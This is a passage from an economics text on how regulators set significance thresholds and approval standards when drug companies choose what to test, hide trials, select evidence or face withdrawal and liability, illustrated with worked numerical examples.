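The p-value of a trial is the probability that a useless product, one no better than a placebo or the existing treatment, would have produced results at least as favourable. A regulator with a threshold of $\alpha$ approves whenever the p-value is $\alpha$ or less, so it approves a useless product with probability $\alpha$. The threshold limits how often useless products are approved, while the approval standard $S$ sets how sure the regulator is when it approves. With an $\alpha$ of 0.025, success in the pivotal trial from the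 earlier example raises the regulator's belief that a product works from 0.3 to 0.93, but from 0.01 to only 0.24. How sure the regulator can be about an approved product therefore depends on which products companies choose to test, and the threshold affects that choice.

### When it pays to test a useless product

Suppose an applicant knows that its product is useless. The trial costs $C$ and approval brings a reward of $R$, so its expected profit from running the trial is $\alpha R - C$. It stays away if

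$$\alpha R \le C, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \alpha \le \frac{C}{R}.$$

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can keep out every applicant it would not want by committing to a test with a threshold of $C/R$. An abstract for an earlier seminar, *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov, 2012), lists three premises: applicants gain from approval even if their product does harm, they know more about the product than the regulator does, and they pay for the data in advance. Henry and Ottaviani make the first and third assumptions, but their applicant and regulator start with the same belief.

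The threshold needed to keep useless products out depends on how much approval is worth to the company. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a 10 million dollar trial that a useless drug passes 5 percent of the time and a good one 80 percent of the time. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company with a useless drug loses 5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth a billion, it gains 40 million. If companies test twenty useless drugs for every good one, 56 percent of approved drugs will be useless. Lowering the significance threshold $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.005 makes the trial unprofitable again for companies with useless drugs.

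The regulator usually doesn't know how many useless products companies could submit for testing. According to an estimate that goes back to Tetenov, companies abandon about 30,000 drug candidates for every one that reaches Phase 3. If companies can profit from submitting useless products, those products might make up nearly everything the regulator approves. If they can't, the worst outcome is that nobody submits anything and the regulator gains nothing. Bates and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that a threshold gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome if and only if it keeps useless products out.

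Thresholds stricter than $C/R$ also pass this test, but they reject more good products. In another of their examples, the trial result is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for a useless product and 1 for a good one. If the reward is five times the cost, a threshold of 0.2 is enough to keep useless products out. The customary 0.05 also keeps them out, but it approves only 26 percent of good products, compared with 56 percent at 0.2.

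The same logic applies when one trial tests several claims, such as a drug's effect on different groups of patients. If the cost is the same however many claims the company tests, each extra claim gives it another chance of a lucky result at no extra cost, so the threshold for each claim should be stricter. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* shows that no correction is necessary if the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims.

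### What the condition implies for drugs

Bates and colleagues apply the condition to drugs, taking the whole cost of the pivotal trials to be 50 million dollars. Trials usually report two-sided p-values, which count extreme results in both directions. Only a favourable result helps the company, so a two-sided threshold of 0.05 means an $\alpha$ of 0.025. A company with a useless drug would profit on average from entering the trials if the reward for approval exceeded 50 million dollars divided by the chance of approval.

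| Requirement for approval | Chance for a useless drug | Entry pays above a reward of |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both below 0.05 | 0.000625 | $80 billion |
| One trial below 0.005 | 0.0025 | $20 billion |
| One trial below 0.01 | 0.005 | $10 billion |
| One trial below 0.05 | 0.025 | $2 billion |
| Two trials, at least one below 0.05 | 0.0494 | about $1 billion |

The first row is the FDA's traditional requirement, which it has loosened. Bates and colleagues include the last row because the FDA occasionally accepts evidence this weak, as it did for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one failed one. Only a company with one of the best-selling drugs in history could profit from testing a placebo under the traditional rule, but a company with an ordinary drug comes close to profiting under the loosest rule.

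The 50 million dollars is an estimated median cost that may already cover two trials. If each trial costs that much and a company with a useless drug runs both at once, entry is profitable only if approval is worth more than 160 billion dollars. But such a company would run the trials one after the other and quit if the first failed. It would need the second trial one time in forty, so its expected cost would be 51.25 million dollars and entry would be profitable above 82 billion. The second trial deters the company almost entirely by making approval less likely, since it adds little to the expected cost.

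Other estimates put the average cost of Phase 3 at more than 250 million dollars, which would multiply the rewards in the table by five. Bates and colleagues prefer the low figure because a company hoping for a lucky result would choose small, cheap trials. Tetenov considers an average Phase 3 trial and arrives at a threshold of about 15 percent, which implies that approval is worth less than seven times the cost of the trial. Bates and colleagues also acknowledge that insurers may pay little for a drug with marginal evidence, and that lawsuits and a damaged reputation deter companies too. The larger weakness in the argument is that hardly any company knows for certain that its drug is useless.

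### What paying for a trial reveals

In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) model an applicant that is unsure whether its product works. The applicant has a prior belief that the regulator can't see, and it chooses to be tested only if it expects to at least recover the cost.

1. An applicant that enters must think its chance of approval is at least $C/R$.
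2. The chance that its product is useless and still gets approved is at most $\alpha$.
3. Dividing the second by the first, the chance that an approved product is useless is at most $\alpha R/C$.

The regulator therefore gets a guarantee about its belief after approval without having a starting belief of its own. The guarantee also doesn't require applicants to be right about their products. If more than this share of approved products were useless, applicants as a group would be losing money on their trials, but drug companies evidently stay in business. I find this version of the argument weaker because it assumes that every product has the same cost and reward. In reality, profits on a few very successful drugs could hide losses on the rest.

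Bates and colleagues recommend a threshold of about a quarter of $C/R$, which keeps the share of approved drugs that are ineffective below 25 percent. They accept that share because society loses more from rejecting an effective drug than from approving an ineffective one. With a cost of 50 million dollars, the recommended threshold is 0.0125 for a drug worth 1 billion and 0.000125 for one worth 100 billion. The two-trial rule, at 0.000625, is twenty times too strict for the 1 billion dollar drug and five times too loose for the 100 billion dollar drug.

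The danger of going above $C/R$ is plain in their simulation, where approval is worth a hundred times the cost and the trial result is again a single number. One percent of applicants think their product has an 80 percent chance of being good, and the others know that theirs is useless. Just below a threshold of 0.01, only the optimists enter and about 3 percent of approved products are useless. Just above it, everyone enters and the share jumps to about 93 percent. (These two percentages and the other calculations in this section that extend the published examples are original.)

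### Long shots and cautious companies

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, ask how pessimistic an applicant can be and still enter. Suppose a trial costs 50 million dollars, approval brings in 1 billion, $\alpha$ is 0.025 and good drugs pass 80 percent of the time. Entry then pays if the applicant believes its drug has at least a 3.2 percent chance of working. If an applicant with exactly that belief wins approval, its drug has a 48 percent chance of being useless, just under the 50 percent limit of Bates and colleagues. The gap is wider when the trial costs a larger share of the reward. Shi and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on the limit in their paper without knowing more about the applicants, because a population made up mostly of such borderline applicants would reach it.

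Keeping out applicants that know their product is useless is therefore not always enough. A regulator that breaks even when it is 60 percent sure a product works can tolerate at most 40 percent of approved products being useless. If it has to allow for the most pessimistic applicant that might enter, and the trial costs a twentieth of the reward, the threshold must be about 0.02, whereas Tetenov's condition would permit 0.05. Tetenov also reaches the threshold $C/R$ for unsure applicants, but by assuming that the regulator's payoff grows with the size of the product's effect.

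Shi and colleagues also allow applicants to be risk-averse, so that they turn down some bets that are profitable on average. A risk-averse applicant must be more confident that its drug works before it enters, so its entry is stronger evidence. In their drug example, a company with 5 billion dollars to spend can run a single trial that costs 200 million, with an $\alpha$ of 0.005. An effective drug earns 25 billion dollars, while a useless one earns 800 million before buyers learn that it doesn't work. The limit on the useless share is 39 percent for a company indifferent to risk and 23 percent for a very cautious one. The formula of Bates and colleagues gives 62.5 percent, and nearly all of the drop to 39 comes from the assumption that a useless drug earns less.

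In this example, a company that knew its drug was useless would never enter, because it would need an $\alpha$ of at least 0.25. Bad approvals come instead from companies that test drugs they think are unlikely to work. If an effective drug earned 50 billion dollars, a company indifferent to risk would enter with a drug it gave a 0.4 percent chance of working, and 56 percent of approvals of such drugs would be mistakes. A regulator that relies on companies' caution can also make the opposite mistake, since a threshold chosen for companies that accept risk may keep out cautious ones with good products.

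### Choosing the size of the trial

In these models the trial has a fixed size. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) instead lets the applicant choose how many patients to enrol. The applicant knows how effective its product is, and pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient. The regulator wants to limit both false positives and false negatives, and it counts a good product that is never tested as a false negative.

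An applicant whose product is worse than the existing treatment enrols the minimum number of patients, since more data would make the product more likely to fail. An applicant with a better product weighs the cost of each extra patient against a higher chance of passing. Hossain and colleagues prove that loosening the threshold never lowers a good product's chance of approval, even though the applicant may respond with a smaller trial.

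They define a critical threshold at which a product exactly as good as the existing treatment breaks even. Below it, no ineffective product enters testing, so tightening further only loses good products. The regulator's best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, but it may be higher if the regulator cares enough about false negatives. Their formulas imply that the critical threshold equals the cost of the smallest permitted trial divided by the reward, which is Tetenov's ratio.

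Using public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, Hossain and colleagues find that a threshold of 0.05 is about right for a drug with median revenue in each group. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2. They conclude that the customary level discourages effective drugs with low revenue, which matches the effect of a uniform standard on small markets in the running example.

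Much of that conclusion depends on what counts as a cost. Their median fixed cost for cancer drugs, about $650 million, includes research as well as trials. A company that has already developed a drug can't recover the research money, so only the remaining cost deters it from testing. For a drug worth $13 billion, a cost of $650 million gives a threshold of 0.05, while a cost of $50 million gives 0.004. The model also has a single test at 0.05, which is much looser than requiring two trials to each pass at that level.

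A regulator that looks only at the trials it receives can misjudge its threshold. In a simulation with many products slightly better than the existing treatment, loosening the threshold raises the failure rate among good products that enter, because the additional entrants are marginal and fail more often than those that would have entered anyway. The total number of good products lost, including those never tested, still falls, but the regulator can't see this from the trials it receives.

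### Evidence as a bet

An ordinary p-value assumes that the applicant fixes the size of the trial in advance. If the applicant instead checks the results at five equally spaced points and applies the first time they would pass at an $\alpha$ of 0.025, a useless product would pass about 7 percent of the time. The reward needed to make testing such a product profitable would then fall by almost two thirds.

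Statisticians avoid this problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from a trial's results. If the product is useless, the e-value is at most 1 on average. It is like the money a gambler has left after staking one dollar on a bet with fair or unfavourable odds. She can keep betting her winnings and stop whenever she likes, but her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. A regulator can likewise multiply the e-values of successive trials and approve the product once the result reaches 20. A useless product then has at most a 5 percent chance of approval, however the applicant times its trials.

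In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates and colleagues use e-values for the case where the regulator doesn't know the applicant's reward. The applicant pays for a trial and chooses in advance a rule that turns the result into a cap on its profits. The regulator accepts any rule under which the average cap for a useless product is no more than the cost of the trial. Suppose the trial costs 50 million dollars. An applicant whose drug could earn at most 1 billion does best with a cap of 1 billion if the result is among the best 5 percent that a useless drug would produce, and a cap of zero otherwise. If the drug could earn 10 billion, the applicant does best with a cap of 10 billion for the best 0.5 percent of results. Each applicant therefore picks the threshold $C/R$, where $C$ is the cost of the trial and $R$ is the most its drug could earn. The scheme needs a regulator that can cap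 profits, which the FDA cannot do.

Artola Velasco and colleagues base their antibiotic subsidy on a procedure that uses e-values to approve products tested in stages. Neither the company nor the regulator knows how well the drug works. In their simulation, the existing treatment cures half of patients and the new drug cures 65 percent. The company can run up to four trials of at most 200 patients, each costing 48.9 million dollars plus 66,000 per patient, and approval is worth 240 million to the company. If approval is worth 2 billion dollars to society, the best subsidy refunds 10.8 percent of the cost. It makes the company about 22 percent less likely to quit but raises social utility by only about 5.5 percent, so most of the procedure's advantage over ordinary trials comes from testing in stages.

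Their e-value protects against approving useless drugs but often misses modest improvements. Each cured patient multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and each uncured one by 0.54. A drug that cures 65 percent of patients needs about 100 patients on average to reach 20. For a drug that cures 60 percent, the evidence tends to shrink as the trials go on, and at least two in five such drugs would never reach 20. One ordinary trial with 800 patients would almost always detect that improvement. The procedure also allows other e-values that would detect it better, but the regulator would have to decide in advance how large an improvement it wanted to find.

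### A fixed amount of evidence or a fixed belief

If a product can only be good or bad, the simplest e-value is the probability of the results for a good product divided by their probability for a bad one. The results add the natural logarithm of this e-value to the log odds that the product is good. If the regulator requires an e-value of 20, every applicant's results must therefore add 3.0 to the log odds, whatever its starting belief. The table compares this rule with the regulator's best promised standard in the running example, without discounting.

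| Starting belief | Belief when the evidence reaches 20 | Best promised standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | none would lead to testing |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

For products with starting beliefs of 0.1 or more, a fixed evidence threshold comes close to the promise a regulator would tailor to each product, and the regulator can announce it without knowing any starting belief. But the threshold also leads some of the weakest products to be tested. An applicant with a belief of 0.05 would not test under any standard the regulator would willingly promise, but with an evidence threshold of 20 it tests until it succeeds or its belief falls to 0.045. If it succeeds, the regulator approves at a belief of 0.51, which is below its break-even belief, and loses 0.22 on average. If weak candidates greatly outnumber good ones, as abandoned drugs do, these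 losses could outweigh the gains from the rest.

Both kinds of model imply a stricter rule for more lucrative products, but for different reasons. Doubling the reward in the running example raises the regulator's best promise from 0.934 to about 0.989, because a more persistent applicant needs less encouragement to keep testing. In Tetenov's model, a larger reward attracts applicants with useless products, and a stricter threshold deters them.

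The models differ most in what the regulator can learn and when the applicant can leave. Henry and Ottaviani's regulator learns nothing from entry, because it already shares the applicant's belief. When the applicant's belief is private, its decision to enter is evidence, and that evidence is stronger the more the trial costs relative to the reward. But an applicant that pays for one trial of fixed size makes its only decision at the start, so these models leave out the good products that a strict standard loses partway through testing. If companies can quit between trials, a regulator that chose $\alpha$ from the entry condition alone would underestimate these losses.

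## Tests the regulator cannot see

In all the models so far, the regulator sees every trial that the applicant runs. Real companies have sometimes kept trials to themselves. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, cites the accusation that GlaxoSmithKline withheld data linking its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behaviour in teenagers. How much a company gains from secrecy depends largely on whether the regulator knows how many trials took place. (The worked figures in this section are original calculations unless the text names their source.)

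### When the regulator can count the trials

Suppose a company can withhold trial results but cannot forge them, and it submits nine results to a regulator that knows it ran ten trials. If the regulator assumed that the missing result was average, every company with a better than average result would show it, and the results still missing would be worse than the regulator had assumed. The regulator would then lower its estimate, which would lead more companies to show their results. In the end only a company with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it, so the regulator treats a missing result as the worst one. This is why Henry and Ottaviani lose little by assuming that results are public.

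Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, shows that full disclosure can occur even if the regulator doesn't see how much research the applicant does. But the applicant then has to do more research than it would if the regulator could see the amount, and it is worse off.

The running example, with a starting belief of 0.3, shows why. Each trial gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and costs 0.08, and the applicant decides how many to run before it sees any result. If the regulator can count the trials, the applicant runs one. A success raises the belief to 0.63, just above the break-even belief, and the applicant's expected payoff is 0.30.

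If the regulator can't count the trials, it has no reason to believe that the applicant ran only one. By secretly running two and showing whichever succeeded, the applicant would raise its chance of approval from 38 to 54 percent, at an extra cost of 0.08. The regulator expects this and asks for more evidence. In the only stable outcome with any testing, the applicant runs three trials and needs two successes. A fourth trial would raise the chance of approval by 7.7 percentage points, which is worth slightly less than the trial's cost. The applicant's payoff falls to 0.10, while the regulator's rises from 0.03 to 0.16.

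Henry concludes that mandatory disclosure can do harm because the extra research can benefit society. In this example, patients gain from the extra trials, but the sum of the two payoffs falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

Companies can also misstate what they found. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Henry and Ottaviani let the applicant report any belief it likes and pay a penalty if the product turns out to be bad. The penalty grows with the size of the lie. (Merck paid over 4.8 billion dollars to settle complaints about its painkiller Vioxx.) The applicant always exaggerates, but the regulator knows by how much and corrects for it. The regulator gains because the expected penalty makes the applicant give up sooner on poor products, which is what the regulator wants in that draft. The same penalty would probably hurt the regulator in the published model, where it wants the applicant to give up later.

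### Repeating a trial until it succeeds

The regulator could work out the number of trials in the example because the applicant fixed it in advance. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, notes that the regulator generally cannot do so when the applicant decides after each result whether to run another trial.

A useless product that passes a trial 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of passing at least once in ten tries. A good product that passes 80 percent of the time is almost certain to do so. The table shows how strong the evidence from a single reported success is if the regulator thinks that the applicant keeps trying until it succeeds, up to some number of tries.

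| Tries the regulator suspects | Useless product passes at least once | Belief after one reported success | Threshold that restores 5% | Good product passes a single trial at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.75 | 0.017 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.52 | 0.0051 | 47% |

If the regulator suspects ten tries, it would reject a product that had passed at the 5 percent level, because its belief that the product is good would be 0.52, which is below break-even. It has to tighten the threshold about tenfold. This hurts an honest applicant that ran only one trial, since it can't prove that there were no others. Its good product now passes 47 percent of the time instead of 80, and it would need 88 percent more patients to get back to 80. The e-values from the previous section don't protect against hidden trials, because the regulator can multiply only the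 e-values that it sees.

The number of tries also depends on the threshold. For an applicant that knows its product is useless, every try has the same expected profit as the first, so Tetenov's threshold of $C/R$ (the cost of a trial divided by the reward for approval) still deters it. Above $C/R$, an applicant that can hide its failed trials keeps testing until it succeeds. If a trial costs 50 million dollars, approval is worth 2 billion and the threshold is 0.05, a useless product is approved 5 percent of the time with a single trial, and every time with unlimited hidden trials.

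Bates and colleagues' limit on the share of useless products among those approved, $\alpha R/C$, also holds when the regulator cannot see every test, because each extra trial of a useless product raises the applicant's costs and the chance of a mistaken approval in the same proportion. Both results assume that each try costs as much as the first, so they don't cover a company that reanalyses old data until something passes.

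Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, find that an applicant that tests in secret and hides its failures can still persuade others by showing enough favourable results, if the tests are accurate enough.

The trial is again right 80 percent of the time and costs 0.08, but the applicant now decides after each result whether to continue. Collecting one favourable result costs 0.10 on average for a good product and 0.40 for a bad one. If the regulator asks for two, even an applicant certain that its product is bad will continue until it has them, so the regulator learns nothing from them. If it asks for three, applicants with poor early results give up, but three favourable results raise the regulator's belief that the product is good only to 0.53. Four raise it to 0.78, and the regulator then approves 79 percent of good products and 10 percent of bad ones.

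If approval were worth twice as much, four favorable results would be uninformative too, because every applicant would keep testing until it had them. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that an applicant cannot persuade the regulator when the stakes are too high and it can pass on only a limited number of results. For a regulator that reads only two trials per drug, hidden testing is therefore most worrying for the most lucrative drugs.

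Secret testing may also hurt the applicant. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each experiment as well. They find that the sender persuades less often than with public experiments, and that the receiver gets better information. A result that would only just convince the regulator if testing were public isn't enough when the applicant could have hidden a worse one and tried again, so the applicant has to produce stronger evidence.

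### When both sides gain from secrecy

Herresthal studies a drug that is already on the market. The company can run free tests up to a deadline, when the regulator either keeps the drug or withdraws it. Unlike Henry and Ottaviani's applicant, this company wants to withdraw a drug it knows is unsafe, perhaps because of lawsuits or its reputation. It differs from the regulator only in having a lower safety standard. Testing may produce proof that the drug is safe or proof that it is unsafe, and the belief that the drug is safe falls as long as testing produces neither.

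Suppose the belief that the drug is safe starts at 0.7, and the regulator will keep the drug if that belief is 0.6 or above. The company would keep it at any belief above 0.2. Proof arrives at an average rate of two per year if the drug is safe and one per year if it is unsafe. The deadline is one year away.

If the tests are public and have found nothing after about five months, the regulator's belief that the drug is safe has fallen to 0.6. The company then stops testing, because more months without news would lead the regulator to withdraw a drug the company still wants to sell. If the tests are hidden, the company tests for the whole year and reports only proof of danger. When the company reports nothing, the regulator's belief is 0.86, so the regulator keeps the drug. Hidden testing leaves both the company and the regulator better off. It leads to the withdrawal of 63 percent of unsafe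 drugs, compared with 36 percent under public testing, and neither kind of testing removes a safe one.

The comparison changes if the company's standard is 0.4, closer to the regulator's. The company then tests for the full year even when the regulator can see the tests, because it would lose less if the drug were withdrawn after a year without proof of safety. The regulator withdraws every unsafe drug and 14 percent of the safe ones. It prefers this to hidden testing, where it withdraws 63 percent of the unsafe drugs and none of the safe ones. So hidden testing helps the regulator only when the conflict of interest is large.

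For the company with a standard of 0.2, Herresthal's formula implies that the regulator does best with a 31 percent chance of seeing the company's full record. The company is then just willing to keep testing, and the regulator withdraws 75 percent of unsafe drugs and 4 percent of safe ones.

Herresthal's result depends on the company caring whether its drug is safe. If the company cares only about staying on the market, hidden and public testing give the same payoffs. She also assumes that tests are free, and costs would reduce testing whether it is hidden or public.

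### Noisy tests and favourable samples

An applicant that must publish every result may still choose what its tests can reveal, for instance by making them less precise. Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, model a sender that controls how noisy a public stream of evidence is and when it stops, assuming that the cost of delay never falls over time. They prove that, for a broad class of reporting policies, the sender does best by adding no noise and choosing only when to stop.

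Noise slows down learning. The sender can produce any spread of final beliefs at least as quickly with clear reports as with noisy ones. Being faster on average isn't quite enough if long delays are especially harmful, so Urgun and Whitmeyer also construct a stopping rule that makes the time taken less variable. On this account, regulators have little reason to worry about applicants that blur their tests.

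The theorem excludes policies under which the public learns faster than the evidence could have arrived, for instance because the sender holds results back and then releases a summary. Urgun and Whitmeyer give an example where this helps the sender. The starting belief is 0.5, the receiver needs a belief of almost 2/3, and delay is harmless until shortly after date one and very harmful after that. The sender says nothing until date one and then quickly reveals only whether the evidence so far is favourable on balance. Half the time the verdict is favourable, which raises the belief to 2/3. With full transparency, the belief reaches 2/3 by date one only about 43 percent of the time. The summary works because it combines barely favourable evidence with strong evidence. A regulator can prevent this by asking for the data as well as the verdict.

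Choosing where to run a test is a different problem, because the applicant may know in advance which site will make its product look better. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment based on a simplified version of a model by Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen. A treatment has an even chance of working at each of two sites, and the evaluator cares about the average of the two. The researcher can test only one site, but before choosing he privately learns whether the treatment works at one of them. He tests that site if it does and the other site if it doesn't.

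This selection raises the chance of a positive result from 50 to 75 percent and lowers the average effect that a positive result implies from 0.75 to 0.67. A negative result becomes more informative, because it shows that the treatment fails at both sites. An evaluator who understands this gains from the selection if the average effect she requires is below 0.5, and loses if it is between 0.5 and 0.75. The researcher can also lose. For example, if the evaluator requires 0.7, a positive result from a randomly chosen site would convince her, but one from a selected site would not.

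In a laboratory experiment, the researchers followed the predicted strategy 84 percent of the time, but the evaluators adjusted for selection much less than they should have. Evaluators with an acceptance threshold of 0.7 accepted 51 percent of positive results when the site was random and 46 percent when the researcher could select it. The theory predicts that they would accept all of them in the first case and none in the second. They also accepted 46 percent when a computer played the researcher by a known rule, so uncertainty about the other player doesn't explain the error. Because of these mistakes, selection never hurt the researchers, but it did hurt the evaluators with the 0.7 threshold. The experiment was small, with 18 pairs and 18 further evaluators facing the computer.

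*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which an informed sender picks what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. It finds that selection often distorts communication more than concealment does. The 2024 version also reports that some receivers do not fully account for this selection. If regulators make the same mistake, the models in this section understate what a company gains from picking its evidence.

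### Registering trials in advance

The obvious remedy is to make applicants register each trial before it starts. In the United States, a 1997 law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and a 2007 law required it to cover more trials in more detail. With a registry, the regulator can see how many trials there were. If ten are listed and the company reports one, the regulator can count the other nine as failures. An honest applicant with a single entry can prove that it ran only one trial. The regulator can then return to the 5 percent threshold, and a good product again passes 80 percent of the time.

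Registration does little to prevent selective sampling, because a researcher who already knows which site is favourable can register a trial there. Felgenhauer also warns of pre-trials that companies run to get around registration. A registry works only if companies comply with it, and Herresthal notes that companies often fail to carry out the safety studies that regulators request after approval, or don't release all the findings.

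A registry can also reduce testing. In the example based on Henry's argument, the applicant runs three trials when the regulator can't count them but only one when it can, and the regulator's payoff drops from 0.16 to 0.03. In Herresthal's model, a company with a low safety standard stops testing after five months instead of twelve.

Both losses arise because the regulator decides case by case after seeing the evidence. If it can make a binding promise, it can have both the registry and the tests. In the first example, it could announce that it will approve only if two of three registered trials succeed, and the applicant would still expect to gain 0.10 by taking part. In the second, it could promise to keep the drug unless the tests prove it unsafe, and the company would test publicly for the full year.

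Felgenhauer raises a more awkward problem, that registration may lead researchers to fake results. In his model a researcher tests a claim that is true with probability 0.5, using a test that is right 80 percent of the time and costs 0.15. Publishing the claim is worth 1 to him if it is true and 0.7 if it is false, and faking a positive result costs 0.75. Without registration, he runs up to four tests in private and gives up if all of them fail. With registration, he can run only one. If it fails, he thinks the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, so publishing it is worth 0.76 to him, slightly more than the cost of faking.

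The journal editor gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses 1 from publishing a false one. Her expected payoff is 0.204 without registration and zero with it, because every claim gets published under registration. An applicant that gains the same from any approval would fake equally often with or without a registry, so this objection, like Herresthal's, applies to applicants that care at least somewhat whether they are right.

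With Felgenhauer's numbers, a small increase in the cost of faking might solve the problem. If audits or more frequent replication raised that cost from 0.75 to 0.77, the researcher would run his one registered test and report it honestly, and the editor's payoff would be 0.30.

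## Approval that can be withdrawn

In the models so far, approval is final, but a drug regulator can order a drug off the market and an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. This power reduces the loss from a mistaken approval. If withdrawal halves that loss in the running example, from 1.5 to 0.75, the regulator's break-even belief falls from 0.6 to 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43.

How much withdrawal really saves depends on how quickly users' experience exposes a bad product, and on whether the regulator then acts. (The figures for the running example in this section are original calculations.)

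### Learning before and after introduction

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry and colleagues add a second phase to Wald's problem, which begins when the product is introduced. In this phase, a good product gives society a steady gain and a bad one causes a steady loss. Users' experience changes the belief that the product is good, at no direct cost and perhaps faster or slower than trials did. A single decision maker needs three standards: a belief $s$ at which to give up testing, a belief $S$ at which to introduce the product, and a belief $z$ between them at which to withdraw it.

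The withdrawal belief is lower than 0.6. At a belief of 0.55 the regulator loses on average by leaving the product on sale for another month, but it also learns from that month, and withdrawal would end the learning for good. With discount rate $r$ and a speed of learning from users $m_2$, the formula in Henry and colleagues' appendix amounts to

$$\frac{z}{1-z} = \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain}}\times\frac{k-1}{k}, \qquad k = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4r/m_2}}{2}.$$

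The first factor is the break-even odds when approval is final. The second is below one and shrinks as users' experience becomes more informative. If withdrawal is free, $z$ is also the new break-even belief for approval, because the regulator can approve at any belief above $z$ and withdraw approval if the belief falls to $z$. The table uses the same mild discounting as earlier sections ($r/m = 0.1$).

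| Speed of learning from users, compared with trials | Break-even and withdrawal belief |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.11 |
| One tenth | 0.36 |
| One twentieth | 0.43 |
| One hundredth | 0.52 |
| Users reveal nothing | 0.60 |

### Fewer trials and more exposed users

A lower break-even belief changes what the applicant does before approval. Suppose that, in one-shot application without discounting, the regulator withdraws every bad product halfway through its market life and never withdraws a good one. The applicant earns half as much from a bad product, but it needs a belief of only 0.43 to get approval.

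| | Approval is final | Withdrawal saves half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval standard | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Rejection standard | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Average testing time (units of $1/m$) | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Good products lost | 10% | 5% |
| Bad products approved | 26% | 54% |

When approval can be withdrawn, paid testing falls by almost half, and users learn the rest after approval. Out of a hundred products, 38 bad ones reach the market instead of 18. Each does half as much harm, but total harm rises slightly, from 27 to 28. The regulator's expected payoff is still zero, as it always is under one-shot application.

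A regulator that can commit to an approval standard before testing starts gives up much less evidence. Its best standard falls only from 0.934 to about 0.885, because the applicant still pays for the trials. At the lower standard, the regulator fails to approve 27 percent of good products instead of 31 percent, and approves 4 percent of bad ones instead of 2 percent.

### Liability, withdrawal orders and authorization

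Henry and colleagues compare three legal frameworks. Liability came first historically, followed by the power to order withdrawal and then agencies that authorize products in advance. In their comparison, the social planner sets the rules and can commit to them, but she cannot force the applicant to keep testing.

| Framework | Gives up testing | Introduces the product | Withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
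| Liability | Applicant | Applicant | Applicant |
| Withdrawal orders | Applicant | Applicant | Planner |
| Authorization | Applicant | Planner | Planner |

Without any of them, an applicant that earns the same from good and bad products would run no tests, introduce every product immediately and never withdraw one. Liability makes a bad product costly to the applicant, which gives it a reason to find out whether its product is good. The applicant then decides when to stop testing as a Wald statistician would, but based on its own payoffs.

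In the running example, a liability of 1.5 for each bad product turns the applicant's gain of 1 into a loss of 0.5, the same as society's loss. The table shows how an applicant with a starting belief of 0.3 behaves when liability is the only rule. Introduction is final and there is no discounting, which isolates the effect of liability on testing.

| Liability for a bad product | Gives up at | Introduces at | Total payoff |
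|---|---|---|---|
| None | no tests | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| 1.25 | 0.095 | 0.413 | 0.308 |
| 1.34 (best) | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0.321 |
| 1.50 (full compensation) | 0.116 | 0.695 | 0.310 |
| Planner's own choice | 0.055 | 0.628 | 0.341 |

Full compensation makes the applicant too cautious, because it bears the whole loss from a bad product but keeps only half the gain from a good one. It gives up testing too early and introduces the product too late. With liability at 1.25, its gain and loss are both half of society's, so in the two-phase model it withdraws a product exactly when the planner would. But it still pays the full cost of tests for half the benefit, so it gives up too early and introduces the product on too little evidence. Henry and colleagues prove that the best liability is always below full compensation when a good product benefits others. The planner sets it lower when the starting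 belief in the product is weak, mainly to keep the applicant testing, and higher when that belief is strong, to prevent hasty introduction.

Withdrawal orders can produce the same withdrawal belief as liability without taking money from the applicant. The applicant therefore expects to earn more from a product that reaches the market than it would under liability, so it keeps testing for longer. It doesn't care whether the product is good, but it still has a reason to test, because a product introduced at a belief just above $z$ will probably come off the market almost immediately, whereas a few favourable test results would keep it there for a long time.

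Whether liability or authorization works better depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the applicant. If they get no benefit, full liability alone gives the planner her ideal outcome. Liability still does better if the benefit is small, but authorization does better if it is large, because liability discourages the testing of products that society wants. In the running example, where others get half of the gain from a good product, the planner reaches 0.341 by setting the approval standard and at most 0.321 through liability.

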